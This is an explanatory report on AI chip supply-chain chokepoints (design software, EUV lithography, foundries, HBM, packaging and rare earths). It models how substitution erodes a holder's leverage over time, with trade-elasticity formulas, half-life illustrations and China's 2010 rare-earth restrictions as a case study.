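# How long supply-chain chokepoint leverage lasts before substitution erodes it

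## What a supply-chain chokepoint is and who holds the ones AI depends on

A supply-chain chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that so few suppliers control that they can hurt buyers by withholding it. Making AI processors, the chips that train and run AI models, involves several such steps, and governments have already used them to put pressure on rivals. The same steps could help enforce an international agreement on AI. If a group of states agreed to limit AI development and one of them broke the agreement, the others could stop selling it advanced chips or the machines that make them. The loss would hurt at first, but the cutoff would hurt less as the offending state drew on its stocks, found other sellers, redesigned its products and built its own plants. A cutoff is a serious penalty if that process takes ten years, but closer to a nuisance if it takes ten months.

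The state or group of states that controls a chokepoint is its holder, and the state that loses access is the target. The holder's leverage is the harm it can do to the target by withholding the input. Leverage does not guarantee success, because a target can suffer serious harm and still refuse to give way. Substitution means everything that lets the target do without the holder's input: stocks, other suppliers, using less, redesign and new production. The half-life of leverage is the time until the harm a holder can do falls to half its initial level, and it measures how quickly substitution erodes leverage.

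The idea of trade as a weapon goes back at least to the economist Albert Hirschman. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), as Barry Eichengreen recounts, showed how a dominant state could arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) moved the argument from pairs of trading partners to networks. They argue that a state with authority over a hub that others cannot easily avoid can shut them out of the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

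Scholars have long disagreed about whether such power lasts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out over time as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman expect the imbalance to endure, because a challenger has to persuade a great many users to leave the existing hub together. But their detailed cases are financial messaging and the internet, where a hub is valuable largely because everyone else uses it. A state that has lost access to chipmaking machines needs a working replacement, whether or not anyone else switches to it. Their argument therefore applies only in part to physical inputs, where how long the power lasts depends mostly on how hard the input is to make. Farrell and Newman also describe an early attempt at substitution. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure behind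 world trade, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless.

### How an AI processor is made, and who controls each step

Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns a written description of what an AI chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can print. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, dominate the market. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share at over 85%, while the market researcher TrendForce gave them 31%, 30% and 13% for 2024, a total of 74%. Part of the gap probably comes from Synopsys's 2025 purchase of the simulation company Ansys, which the higher figure includes. Customers rarely leave, mostly because each program takes the output of the one before, so a designer who replaces an early tool has to run all the later stages again. Factories also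 require customers to check a design with specified software before they will accept it.

The design then goes to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* describes the process. Machines deposit a thin layer of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the film. After the film is developed, reactive gases etch away the material the film no longer covers. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. A wafer can spend up to six months going through hundreds of steps.

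Lithography determines how small the features can be. The smallest printable structure, CD, follows the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ accounts for the rest of the process. A shorter wavelength prints finer patterns, so the most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light for their most intricate layers and deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light for the others. A fab without EUV can expose the same layer several times with DUV, but this takes more steps and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work to specification.

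ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of EUV lithography machines. It also has about 83% of the whole lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and in 2025 it shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of DUV. That is few enough for a government to track each machine to its destination. Other firms supply the tools for deposition, etching and inspection. The four largest equipment suppliers after ASML are the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

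Most companies that design AI processors don't own a fab. They order from foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and mainly from TSMC in Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC's share to be only 44% for 2026 under a broader definition of the market that includes companies that manufacture their own designs. The narrower definition is more relevant to AI because the best AI processors use leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced processes in volume production. Taiwan accounts for more than 90% of leading-edge manufacturing according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, and Klingler-Vidra (2026),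 in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, gives the same figure for TSMC alone.

AI processors sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, so that they spend less time waiting for data. Only three companies have a measurable share of the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50%, South Korea's Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026.

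Packaging joins the processor and the memory. The leading AI chips use a TSMC method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which sets the two side by side on a thin slice of silicon. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply constraints* reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced wafers. Withholding HBM or packaging would fall almost entirely on AI, while withholding wafers would also hit phones and computers. A state that kept some supply of advanced wafers could substitute by moving them from phones to AI, but it would have no comparable reserve of HBM.

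All these steps depend on materials, for which good public figures are scarcer. Japanese firms are prominent in silicon wafers, light-sensitive films and the insulating film inside chip packages. An unsigned website, The Machine Behind AI, lists Ajinomoto as the sole maker of that insulating film and gives an estimate of more than five years to replace it, which deserves little weight without better evidence. China holds the chokepoint in minerals, further up the supply chain. Its plants refine most of the world's rare earths, a family of metals used in powerful magnets, including those in the motors of precision machinery. The heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, are scarcer and keep magnets strong at high temperature.

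| Step | Main suppliers and latest share | Home states | What a target could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, over 85% by Kundojjala and colleagues' count | United States, Germany | Chinese software, copies already in hand |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | Repeated DUV exposures |
| Contract chipmaking, all generations | TSMC, 72.5% in Q2 2026, by TrendForce's count | Taiwan | Samsung, SMIC and smaller foundries |
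| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% in Q2 2026, by Counterpoint Research's count | South Korea, United States | Stocks, Chinese memory makers |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Other packaging methods |
| Refined rare earths | Chinese refiners, most of world output | China | New refineries elsewhere, magnets that use less |

### Why a large share is not always a chokepoint

ASML's position in EUV is a full chokepoint because a chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML cannot buy an EUV machine at all. SK Hynix's large share of the HBM market gave it a weaker hold. Its share fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung then overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion.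 Bernstein based the estimate on South Korean export statistics, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Part of the explanation is qualification, the testing by which a buyer approves a new supplier, plant or material. SK Hynix had technical trouble with the newest generation of HBM, and customers approved it late, when Samsung was already shipping. SK Hynix's lead shrank within about a year without any government forcing buyers to switch.

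That speed is weak evidence of how China would fare without HBM, because the supplier that gained was another South Korean company with its own fabs and years of experience. If South Korea and the United States act together, they can withhold the output of all three firms, and the target cannot turn from one to another. HBM is then a chokepoint even though no single company holds one. Farrell and Newman argue more generally that when hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states have to coordinate before they can use them. Leverage depends on which sellers a buyer can still turn to after every cooperating state has cut it off, and on how quickly those sellers can expand. Market share doesn't measure this, because it reflects a company's position among buyers who are free to choose.

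Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies advanced packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip production from late 2024 to early 2025. This kind of bottleneck arises when demand exceeds capacity, and it requires neither a holder nor hostile intent. But it can make a cutoff more damaging, because an alternative supplier with a full order book has no spare capacity.

### Pressure in both directions

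The coalition is the United States together with the allies whose firms supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 2019 the United States cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei, and in October 2022 it extended controls to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole. It tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024, and blacklisted dozens more Chinese entities in March 2025. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims of the 2022 rules: to deny China high-end chips, the software and equipment for making its own chips, and the components for building its own equipment. Only the first hurts China immediately, while the other two are meant to slow substitution. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, spoke of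 achieving much of the plan in "five or six years".

Governments can withhold some inputs more easily than others. Chipmaking machines are easier to withhold than chips because they are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain without help, while chips are small and made by the million. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chiplets, the smaller pieces of silicon that make up a processor, for its AI chips, and three men allegedly used false pretences to buy $390 million worth of servers containing banned NVIDIA processors. Design software can very likely cross a border unnoticed, but a smuggled copy probably becomes less useful as fabs introduce processes that need newer versions.

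The coalition also has gaps. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which covers the first phase of the controls, found that the Dutch rules applied to only a few products and that Japan required licences for 23 types of technology without naming China as a country of concern. It also found that Chinese chipmakers bought Dutch and Japanese machines in bulk before the rules took full effect. Taiwan joined Pax Silica, a U.S.-led effort to secure technology supply chains, in 2026, but only as a non-signatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations*.

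China has pushed back in two ways. In May 2023 it barred operators of key domestic infrastructure from buying Micron's products. In July 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals important in chipmaking. Only the licensing is chokepoint leverage, because it threatens to withhold an input rather than a market. A state that depends on foreign chips can still control a mineral that the chip suppliers need, and it can stop issuing licences long before it could build a fab.

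In late May 2025, the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling design software to China without a licence, according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). By the middle of the year, TrendForce reported, Washington had agreed to let exports of design software, ethane and jet engines resume on condition that Beijing kept its promise to speed up approvals for exports of critical minerals. The two sides traded access to one chokepoint for access to another before either had had time to replace what it was missing. This is a single episode, and Washington may have meant the software ban as a bargaining chip from the start, but it suggests that a cutoff against a state with chokepoints of its own can end well before substitution erodes much of the leverage behind it.

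If neither side gives way, China works to replace the coalition's machines, memory and chips while the coalition works to replace Chinese minerals, each starting with the stocks it holds when trade stops. The concessions the coalition can extract then depend on how quickly it finds substitutes compared with China. Leverage over lithography that lasts a decade is less useful if the coalition's machine builders run short of magnets in the first year, but it becomes more useful once new refineries outside China are running.

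## How substitution wears down leverage, in formulas and numbers

A target that loses an input first uses up its stocks. If it eventually secures a new supply as cheap and as good as the old one, the holder has no leverage left. The steps in between overlap and run at very different speeds.

| Stage | Rough duration | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing down stocks | Begins at once, ends when the stocks run out | Size of the stocks |
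| Rerouting purchases to other suppliers | Months, sometimes years | Spare capacity elsewhere, qualification |
| Using less of the input | Months for small changes | Fixed production recipes |
| Redesigning products | Years for large changes | Engineering, retooling, new qualification |
| Building new supply | Months to years | Construction, equipment, skills |
| Matching the old supplier's cost and quality | Years, with no reliable general figure | Experience, yield, scale |

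Most of these durations come from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025), which mentions them in passing and for manufacturing in general, so they are only a starting point. Chipmaking is probably at the slow end, because wafers take so long to process that even an order moved to a working plant with free capacity produces no chips for months.

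Stocks last longer than their size suggests because the target also uses less and finds other suppliers while drawing on them. A stock worth six months of normal use lasts twelve months if the target can buy a quarter of its needs elsewhere and do without another quarter. If new supply arrives before the stock runs out, the chokepoint holder can't do its full harm. How soon a cutoff hurts production also depends on whether the input is used up or durable. A magnet maker uses up rare earths every day, but a lithography machine works for years, so a fab that can't buy new machines can keep producing long after it loses the ability to expand.

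### Why the harm is greatest at the start

Suppose a car needs a chip that costs a few cents, and the only plant that makes the chip stops selling it. In the first months, the carmaker loses the sale of every car it can't finish. Once another plant makes the chip, even at several times the price, the carmaker pays only the extra cents per car. This contrast is central to Elliott and Jackson's model, in which the short-run loss depends on the value of all the final products that contain the missing input, and the long-run loss depends on the extra cost of getting the input some other way.

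Their numerical example uses the world market for integrated circuits, worth about $500 billion. If chipmaking becomes 5% less productive, the long-run loss is roughly 5% of that, or $25 billion. Final goods that use chips are worth about $5 trillion, and in the short run the same shock stops production of 5% of them, a loss of $250 billion. Adjustment therefore removes nine-tenths of the harm, which is more than three halvings. The model doesn't specify how many years this takes. The long-run rule holds only for small shocks, and a cutoff that removes nearly all of an input would cause a larger permanent loss than the example suggests.

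Elliott and Jackson also describe an intermediate period, in which workers and technology stay fixed but prices can change. Scarce chips then go to the buyers who value them most, which reduces the total loss. A government can also order this kind of reallocation, for instance by shifting advanced wafers from phones to AI. So, at least where the input has many uses, a chokepoint holder may have considerable leverage over a country's economy but less over its AI development.

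Leverage also depends on how much using it harms the holder. Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another by the damage it can do per unit of damage to its own industries. They cite China's rare earths and magnets as an example of a strong position, because the industry is small at home and supplies high-value production abroad.

### What a given share of supply is worth

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives a formula for how leverage depends on the share of supply a holder controls. It makes the standard assumption in trade economics that buyers regard the same kind of good from different countries as similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers switch between sources. If s is 2 and one country's version becomes 1% more expensive relative to another's, the quantity bought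 from that country falls by about 2% relative to the other.

Take everything of one kind that the target imports and call it a basket. Each supplier helps to keep the basket cheap, and it helps more if its price is low and its product suits the buyers. When s is constant, these contributions simply add up, and each supplier's part of the sum equals its share of the target's spending on the basket. A holder with a share w of that spending removes a fraction w of the sum when it stops selling, which leaves 1 − w. The cost of the basket is proportional to the sum raised to the power −1/(s − 1). The cutoff therefore multiplies the cost by

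price factor = (1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

This calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers keep their prices the same. The cost rises because the target has to get the same use out of fewer, less suitable products. Most buyers would buy less rather than pay 20 times as much, and the price factor shows how strong the pressure to cut back would be.

| Share withheld, w | Price factor if s = 2 | Price factor if s = 6 |
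|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |

Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 as their benchmark for goods and for services other than finance, and the lowest value they test is 2. With s at 6, a holder of 95% of the supply can make the basket somewhat less than twice as expensive, which is painful but bearable. With s at 2, it can make the basket 20 times as expensive, which is all but unaffordable, and with s at 1.5, 400 times as expensive.

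The first few points of market share that rivals gain reduce the holder's leverage the most. With s at 2, a fall in control from 95% to 85% cuts the price factor by two-thirds. Rivals then have to gain another 35 points to bring it down to 2. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a target can gain much of its security from a modest amount of diversification, and that a holder should be wary of overusing its power because doing so prompts others to diversify.

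To get from the price of a basket to leverage, they define a holder's power as the fall in the logarithm of the profits of the target's firms. In a simple case, where the elasticity between home and foreign goods is 1, it works out as

power = 4 × (share of spending on the input) × (foreign part of that spending) × ln(1 / (1 − w)) / (s − 1)

The 4 comes from their assumption about returns to scale. For example, if an input makes up 1% of spending and is all imported, with w at 95% and s at 2, the formula gives 0.12, a loss of about 11% of profits.

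Home production enters the formula by reducing the part of spending that goes to foreign suppliers. This is important for China because it has few other foreign sources of advanced chips once the coalition acts together. If Chinese buyers moved half of their spending on an imported input to domestic products that served them equally well, the coalition's power would fall by half, even if it still controlled 95% of the imports.

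### The half-life of leverage

Leverage over the basket halves when the rivals' share reaches the square root of its starting value. At 95% control, ln(1 / (1 − w)) is about 3.0. It falls to 1.5 when the holder's control falls to about 78%, as rivals grow from 5% of the basket to 22%. Rivals who start at 1% need to reach 10%, and rivals who start at 10% need to reach 32%. The halving point is the same whatever s is, because the logarithm is divided by the same s − 1 before and after the rivals grow.

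How long this takes depends on how fast the rivals grow. If their share starts at 5% and grows by 25% a year, it reaches 22% after about 6.7 years. This is an illustration and not an estimate for any real chokepoint. The table varies both assumptions.

| Annual growth of rivals' share | Half-life, starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 years | 16 years | 12 years |
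| 25% | 10 years | 6.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 100% | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |

The growth rate matters more than the starting share over the ranges shown. Steady growth makes leverage fall in a straight line, unlike radioactive decay, where the term half-life comes from. In the 6.7-year case, the second half would disappear in another 6.7 years if rivals kept up their pace until they had the whole market. They probably wouldn't, because growth usually slows as a market fills, so some leverage is likely to remain.

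How long leverage lasts also depends on how one measures harm. A logarithmic measure suits a target that responds to a high price by buying less. If one instead counts the extra cost of the basket, then with s at 2, leverage halves when control has fallen only to 90.5%, which takes 2.9 years in the same illustration. A holder loses the ability to make an input prohibitively expensive well before it loses the ability to do serious harm.

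Clayton and colleagues offer one real case, Russia's dependence on foreign financial services. After its seizure of Crimea in 2014 brought a first round of sanctions, Russia built its own interbank messaging system. In one set of trade data, the share of Russia's imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93% to 84%. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the allies' financial power over Russia roughly halved. The change in share lowers the logarithm by only about 31%, and much of the remaining loss of power reflects Russia's lower total spending on foreign financial services. The case shows how a nine-point shift can matter, but the data are poor. Another data set shows the share almost unchanged, and Clayton and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

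The formula is hard to apply to a cutoff already under way. Once the holder stops selling, the target buys everything from other suppliers, however bad or expensive their products are, so market shares no longer measure the remaining leverage. The relevant w is the share the holder would win back if it offered to sell again. A target may announce that it makes all of its own chips and still be badly hurt by the cutoff, because its firms would return to the old supplier the next day if they could. This is why matching cost and quality is a stage of substitution, even though it comes after the shortage has ended.

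### How buyers become more flexible

So far s has stayed fixed while rivals grew, but buyers also find it easier to switch over time. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) measured this in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* by tracking how imports responded in each of the ten years after a tariff change.

Comparing tariffs and imports directly would mislead, because a surge of imports can itself lead a government to raise tariffs. Boehm and colleagues avoid this problem by using a World Trade Organization rule. A member must charge the same tariff on a product, the most-favoured-nation rate, to all other members except those with which it has a preferential trade agreement. A government that changes its tariff on shoes probably has its main shoe suppliers in mind, but the change also affects minor suppliers who had nothing to do with the decision. Boehm and colleagues leave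 out each importer's ten largest suppliers and compare the minor ones' sales with those of countries whose trade agreements exempt them from the change.

The data cover 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018. Governments partly reverse many tariff changes, so Boehm and colleagues divide the change in trade after a given number of years by the tariff change still in force at that point. The result is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which imports fall when a tariff raises their price by 1%.

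| Years after the tariff change | Trade elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 2.12 |

The elasticity estimates settle at around 2 after seven to ten years. They get halfway from the first-year figure to the ten-year figure only between the sixth and seventh years. The jump at that point is so steep that some of it is probably noise, but the slow start is clear. The long-run figure is also less certain than it looks in the table, since the ten-year elasticity is about 1.5 when Boehm and colleagues leave out only the five largest suppliers instead of ten.

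The study's elasticity corresponds to s in the simplest trade model, in which products differ by country of origin. The study measures the value of imports before tariffs. Exporters barely changed their pre-tariff prices, so buyers bore the whole tariff, and import values fell only because quantities did. In the simple model, the quantity falls by s percent for each 1% the tariff adds to the price, which puts the long-run s at about 2. Clayton and colleagues take their low value of 2 from this study, so the two works aren't independent evidence for that figure.

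Boehm and colleagues also build a richer model in which s stays at 1.1 and the rest of the long-run response comes from firms gradually entering or leaving the export market. The distinction makes little practical difference to a target, which is waiting partly for new sellers to arrive. But anyone who raises s over time to reflect the entry of new suppliers, and also lowers w for the same reason, counts that entry twice and will make leverage appear to vanish too quickly.

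Long-run elasticities vary widely around these averages, from about 0.75 to 5 depending on the product. Leather goods and textiles are at the high end, and optical and precision instruments are among the lowest. An EUV machine is more like a precision instrument, so an s of 2 may well be too high for it.

Tariffs are also a mild shock compared with an embargo. After a tariff, many buyers will pay a little more to stay with their old supplier and avoid the trouble of switching. A cutoff removes that option and may also bring government money and a burst of innovation, all of which could speed up substitution. But buyers who respond to a tariff can usually turn to firms that already make the product. If no other firm makes it, ten years may not be enough. Boehm and colleagues found similar elasticities for larger and smaller tariff changes, but even the larger ones left trade open. Their seven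 to ten years is best read as the time ordinary trade takes to adjust when alternatives exist.

### Why the formula fails in the first year

The price formula works only when the elasticity, s, is above 1. At the first-year figure of 0.76, the exponent 1/(s − 1) is negative, so the basket appears to get cheaper when suppliers leave. As s approaches 1 from above, the price factor grows without limit, because every source in the model becomes indispensable and losing even a minor one stops production. At the fifth-year figure of 1.24, losing a supplier with 95% of supply would multiply the cost by more than 260,000, which is not a realistic estimate. The formula therefore gives usable answers only for the later years, once buyers have had time to adjust.

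Clayton and colleagues explicitly model the medium run, in which buyers can rearrange all their purchases after a cutoff. They leave the time it takes to build new supply for later work. They also assume that the target is too small to affect world prices. This assumption fits China poorly, because its sudden demand would push up the remaining suppliers' prices, so the formula probably understates the coalition's leverage.

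The richer model of Boehm and colleagues can't reproduce the first-year figure either, since its firms can set sensible prices only if s is above 1. A low response to a small tariff doesn't prove that buyers could never replace a supplier, because many have contracts, designs and approved parts that they won't change within a year to save a few percent.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models this early period with fixed prices, so shortages lead to rationing. A buyer that loses a supplier turns to its remaining suppliers in proportion to what it already bought from each. In the main version, 10% of the forbidden trade continues through evasion, and 30% of the trade displaced by the cutoff is not replaced.

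The model also treats different inputs as complements, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. This elasticity is separate from s, which describes switching between suppliers of the same input. Steel from one country can replace steel from another much more easily than steel can replace coal. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) uses a similar short-run range for the elasticity between inputs, equivalent to 0.5 to 0.8, and cites evidence from Indian factories that it rises well above 1 in the long run.

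With an elasticity of 0.5, losing most of a cheap input can seriously hurt a producer. Under the rule that Bhattathiripad and Veetil use, a producer that loses 95% of an input accounting for 1% of its purchases gets about 16% less out of its whole bundle of inputs. If it loses 99%, it gets about half as much as with full supply. The last few percent of supply matter most, much as they do in the formula of Clayton and colleagues, so small stocks, smuggling and minor suppliers can take away a large part of a holder's early leverage.

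Bhattathiripad and Veetil apply the model to 80 economies with 50 industries each and cut off trade between each pair of countries in turn. A complete break in trade between the United States and China reduces economic activity by 1.4% in China and 0.6% in the United States. These losses look small next to a price factor of 20 because the two calculations cover different cases. The industries are so broad that EUV machines and rare earths are grouped with thousands of other products, and only two countries stop trading, so China can still buy from the rest of the coalition. The model also assumes that buyers and sellers immediately replace 70% of the displaced trade, which may be reasonable for ordinary goods but is far too optimistic for a chokepoint.

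The model also doesn't show how the losses change over time. Bhattathiripad and Veetil solve a second version in which prices adjust to balance supply and demand, but factories and technology stay the same. Comparing the two versions shows how much flexible prices affect the losses, but the half-life of leverage depends mainly on new suppliers and new designs.

### Applying the formula to a complete monopoly

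For most of the AI supply chain, w is the hardest number to choose because it depends on how broadly one defines the basket. If the Netherlands alone withheld ASML's machines, w would be about 83% for lithography as a whole, judging by ASML's share of the world market. With s at 2, the price factor would be about 6. For EUV machines alone, w is 100% and the price factor is infinite. DUV machines can only partly replace EUV machines, so neither definition is quite right, and a single price factor for lithography would be falsely precise.

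Leverage is infinite, and has no half-life, until someone else can supply the product. With s at 2, a rival that supplies 1% of the basket brings the price factor down to 100, and one that supplies 10% brings it down to 10. The formula doesn't include the wait for the first working alternative, which for EUV could easily be longer than the 6.7 years in the illustration. For rare earths, some production already exists outside China, so the rivals' growth rate is more useful to know than that wait.

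## How fast targets adapted to past cutoffs

Past cutoffs provide rough measurements of what the formula leaves open: how fast rival suppliers grow, how quickly buyers learn to use less, and how long a shortage hurts. Only a few good cases exist, and in most of them the chokepoint holder continued some sales. China's 2010 rare-earth restrictions are among the best documented.

### China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010

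Most of the 17 rare earths are fairly common, but they occur mixed together in ores that usually contain radioactive thorium. They are so alike chemically that separating them is slow and costly. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) traces China's rise from 27% of world output in 1990 to 98% of mine production in 2009. Cheap labour, lax environmental rules and decades of state support all helped. Meanwhile, processing plants in France and Japan were shutting down, and the Mountain Pass mine in California had stopped production.

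In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, after several years of smaller cuts. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the disputed Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands, and Japanese firms began reporting that Chinese customs was holding back shipments to Japan. In a Japanese government survey that October, all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported trouble importing them (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). Chinese officials denied that there was a ban, and some scholars also doubt there was one, because Japanese customs data show no clear drop in imports.

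Japan released the trawler's captain within days of the first press reports of a ban. Shipments resumed in early November, according to the Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010). The embargo, if there was one, therefore lasted about six weeks. China removed its export quotas only in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Most of the evidence on adjustment is about the quotas rather than the embargo.

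Prices rose about 10-fold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium. They peaked in mid to late 2011 and, according to Alfaro and colleagues, stayed high for about five years. The consultancy Adamas Intelligence reports that the price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, and that the rally began months before the dispute with Japan.

During the crisis, firms with stocks of rare earths refused to draw them down because they feared they couldn't replenish them. Others rushed to buy more. According to RUSI's *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance*, this rush worsened a price bubble that lasted more than a year. One Japanese company, Santoku, kept a year's supply of recyclable waste from magnet grinding. Its customers asked it to build the reserve up to two years' supply instead of using it. Private stocks may therefore do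 little to soften the first months of a cutoff, and can make them worse.

Using less brought the first real relief. Japan imported 28,500 tons of rare earths in 2010 but 6,100 tons in the first half of 2012, an annual rate about 57% lower, according to Seaman (2012). Some of that fall probably came from buyers drawing down their stockpiles, and some Japanese manufacturers began moving production to China, which lowers Japan's imports but increases its dependence. Japan's trade ministry also mostly subsidized using less. It offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million), and of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to reduce use or find substitutes, 62 to recycle and only 7 to find other suppliers.

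Japan took longer to find other suppliers. In Vekasi's trade data, China supplied over 90% of Japan's rare-earth imports by quantity before the crisis and around 60% in early 2018. A fall in control from 90% to 60% reduces leverage by 60% on Clayton and colleagues' logarithmic measure, so leverage's half-life was under seven and a half years. Rival suppliers' share grew by about 20% a year over that period, close to the 25% in the earlier illustration.

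Japan's progress in reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths then stalled. Japan had hoped to get China's share below 50% by 2025, according to Quartz, but Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) still puts it at 60%. Even that figure understates Japan's dependence, because many of the imports from Vietnam originated in Chinese mines and the data combine heavy rare earths with the more plentiful light ones, which are easier to find elsewhere.

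Vekasi tests whether the embargo sped up Japan's search for suppliers or whether high prices would have been enough. The test uses a vector error correction model, which separates the long-run relationship between variables from their short-run movements. The model uses monthly data from 2005 to 2014 on supplier diversity, the relative price of Chinese rare earths and the unused export quota, and treats the embargo as an outside shock. Quotas and prices don't fully explain Japan's response. The United States faced a similar market without the embargo, and its supplier base became more diverse at first but then lost some of that diversity. One version of the test represents the embargo with a variable that switches on in September 2010 and stays on, so it could also pick up other changes after that date. Still, the comparison suggests that the holder of a chokepoint loses leverage faster when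 buyers see a political threat behind the shortage.

### How scarcity led to innovation

Alfaro and colleagues calculated how much of five rare earth elements each manufacturing industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, per dollar of output. They then weighted each element by how hard it is to replace, on an index from 0 to 100. An industry that relies on dysprosium, which has poor substitutes, therefore counts as more exposed than one that uses the same value of an easily replaced element.

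Alfaro and colleagues used data on about 30,000 rare-earth patents worldwide. They used GPT-4 to assign each patent to an industry and identify those that described ways to use rare earths more efficiently or do without them. They compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using data from 2002 to 2018 and controlling for each industry's overall patenting, subsidies and demand.

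Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more of these patents after the shock. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, mostly because of larger quantities rather than higher prices. Neither effect appeared clearly in China, where rare earths remained plentiful. One of the patents, from the South Korean firm Daesung Electric, describes a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet and cites rising rare-earth prices as the reason. The surge in patents ended after 2015, once China had lifted its restrictions.

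The export result compares exposed industries with less exposed ones in the same country, so the country as a whole may still have lost. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a trade model that represents the quotas as a Chinese export tax. With technology fixed, other countries lose between 0.041% and 0.076% of GDP. When firms can direct their research towards using less of the rare earths, the losses fall by roughly two-thirds, to between 0.013% and 0.029%. The model compares two end states and doesn't estimate how many years this improvement takes, but the patent data suggest a few.

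### Why high prices did limited damage

In *Market structure and economic sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) examined how much the embargo harmed Japan. They chose the episode because it looked like a best case for a sanction, with a dominant seller and a buyer that badly needed the product. They found that the Japanese market adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm. They concluded that a seller's dominance is a poor guide to the damage it can do unless one also considers how the market can adjust.

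This is compatible with a 45-fold price increase because manufacturers need so little of each element. If a rare earth makes up 0.1% of a product's cost, a tenfold price rise adds 0.9% to the total and a 45-fold rise adds 4.4%. That hurts a motor manufacturer but won't close the factory. The quotas also left rare earths available to anyone who would pay, and the reported ban ended before most users could run out. In Elliott and Jackson's terms, buyers mostly paid the long-run cost of a more expensive input and avoided the much larger short-run cost of going without it. So we can probably infer little from Gholz and Hughes's finding about a complete embargo that lasts for years.

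### Why China kept its hold on processing

According to RUSI, China's share of rare-earth mining fell from 95% to 60%, but China still does nearly 90% of the processing. Ore mined elsewhere is of little use to a target that has to send it to China for refining.

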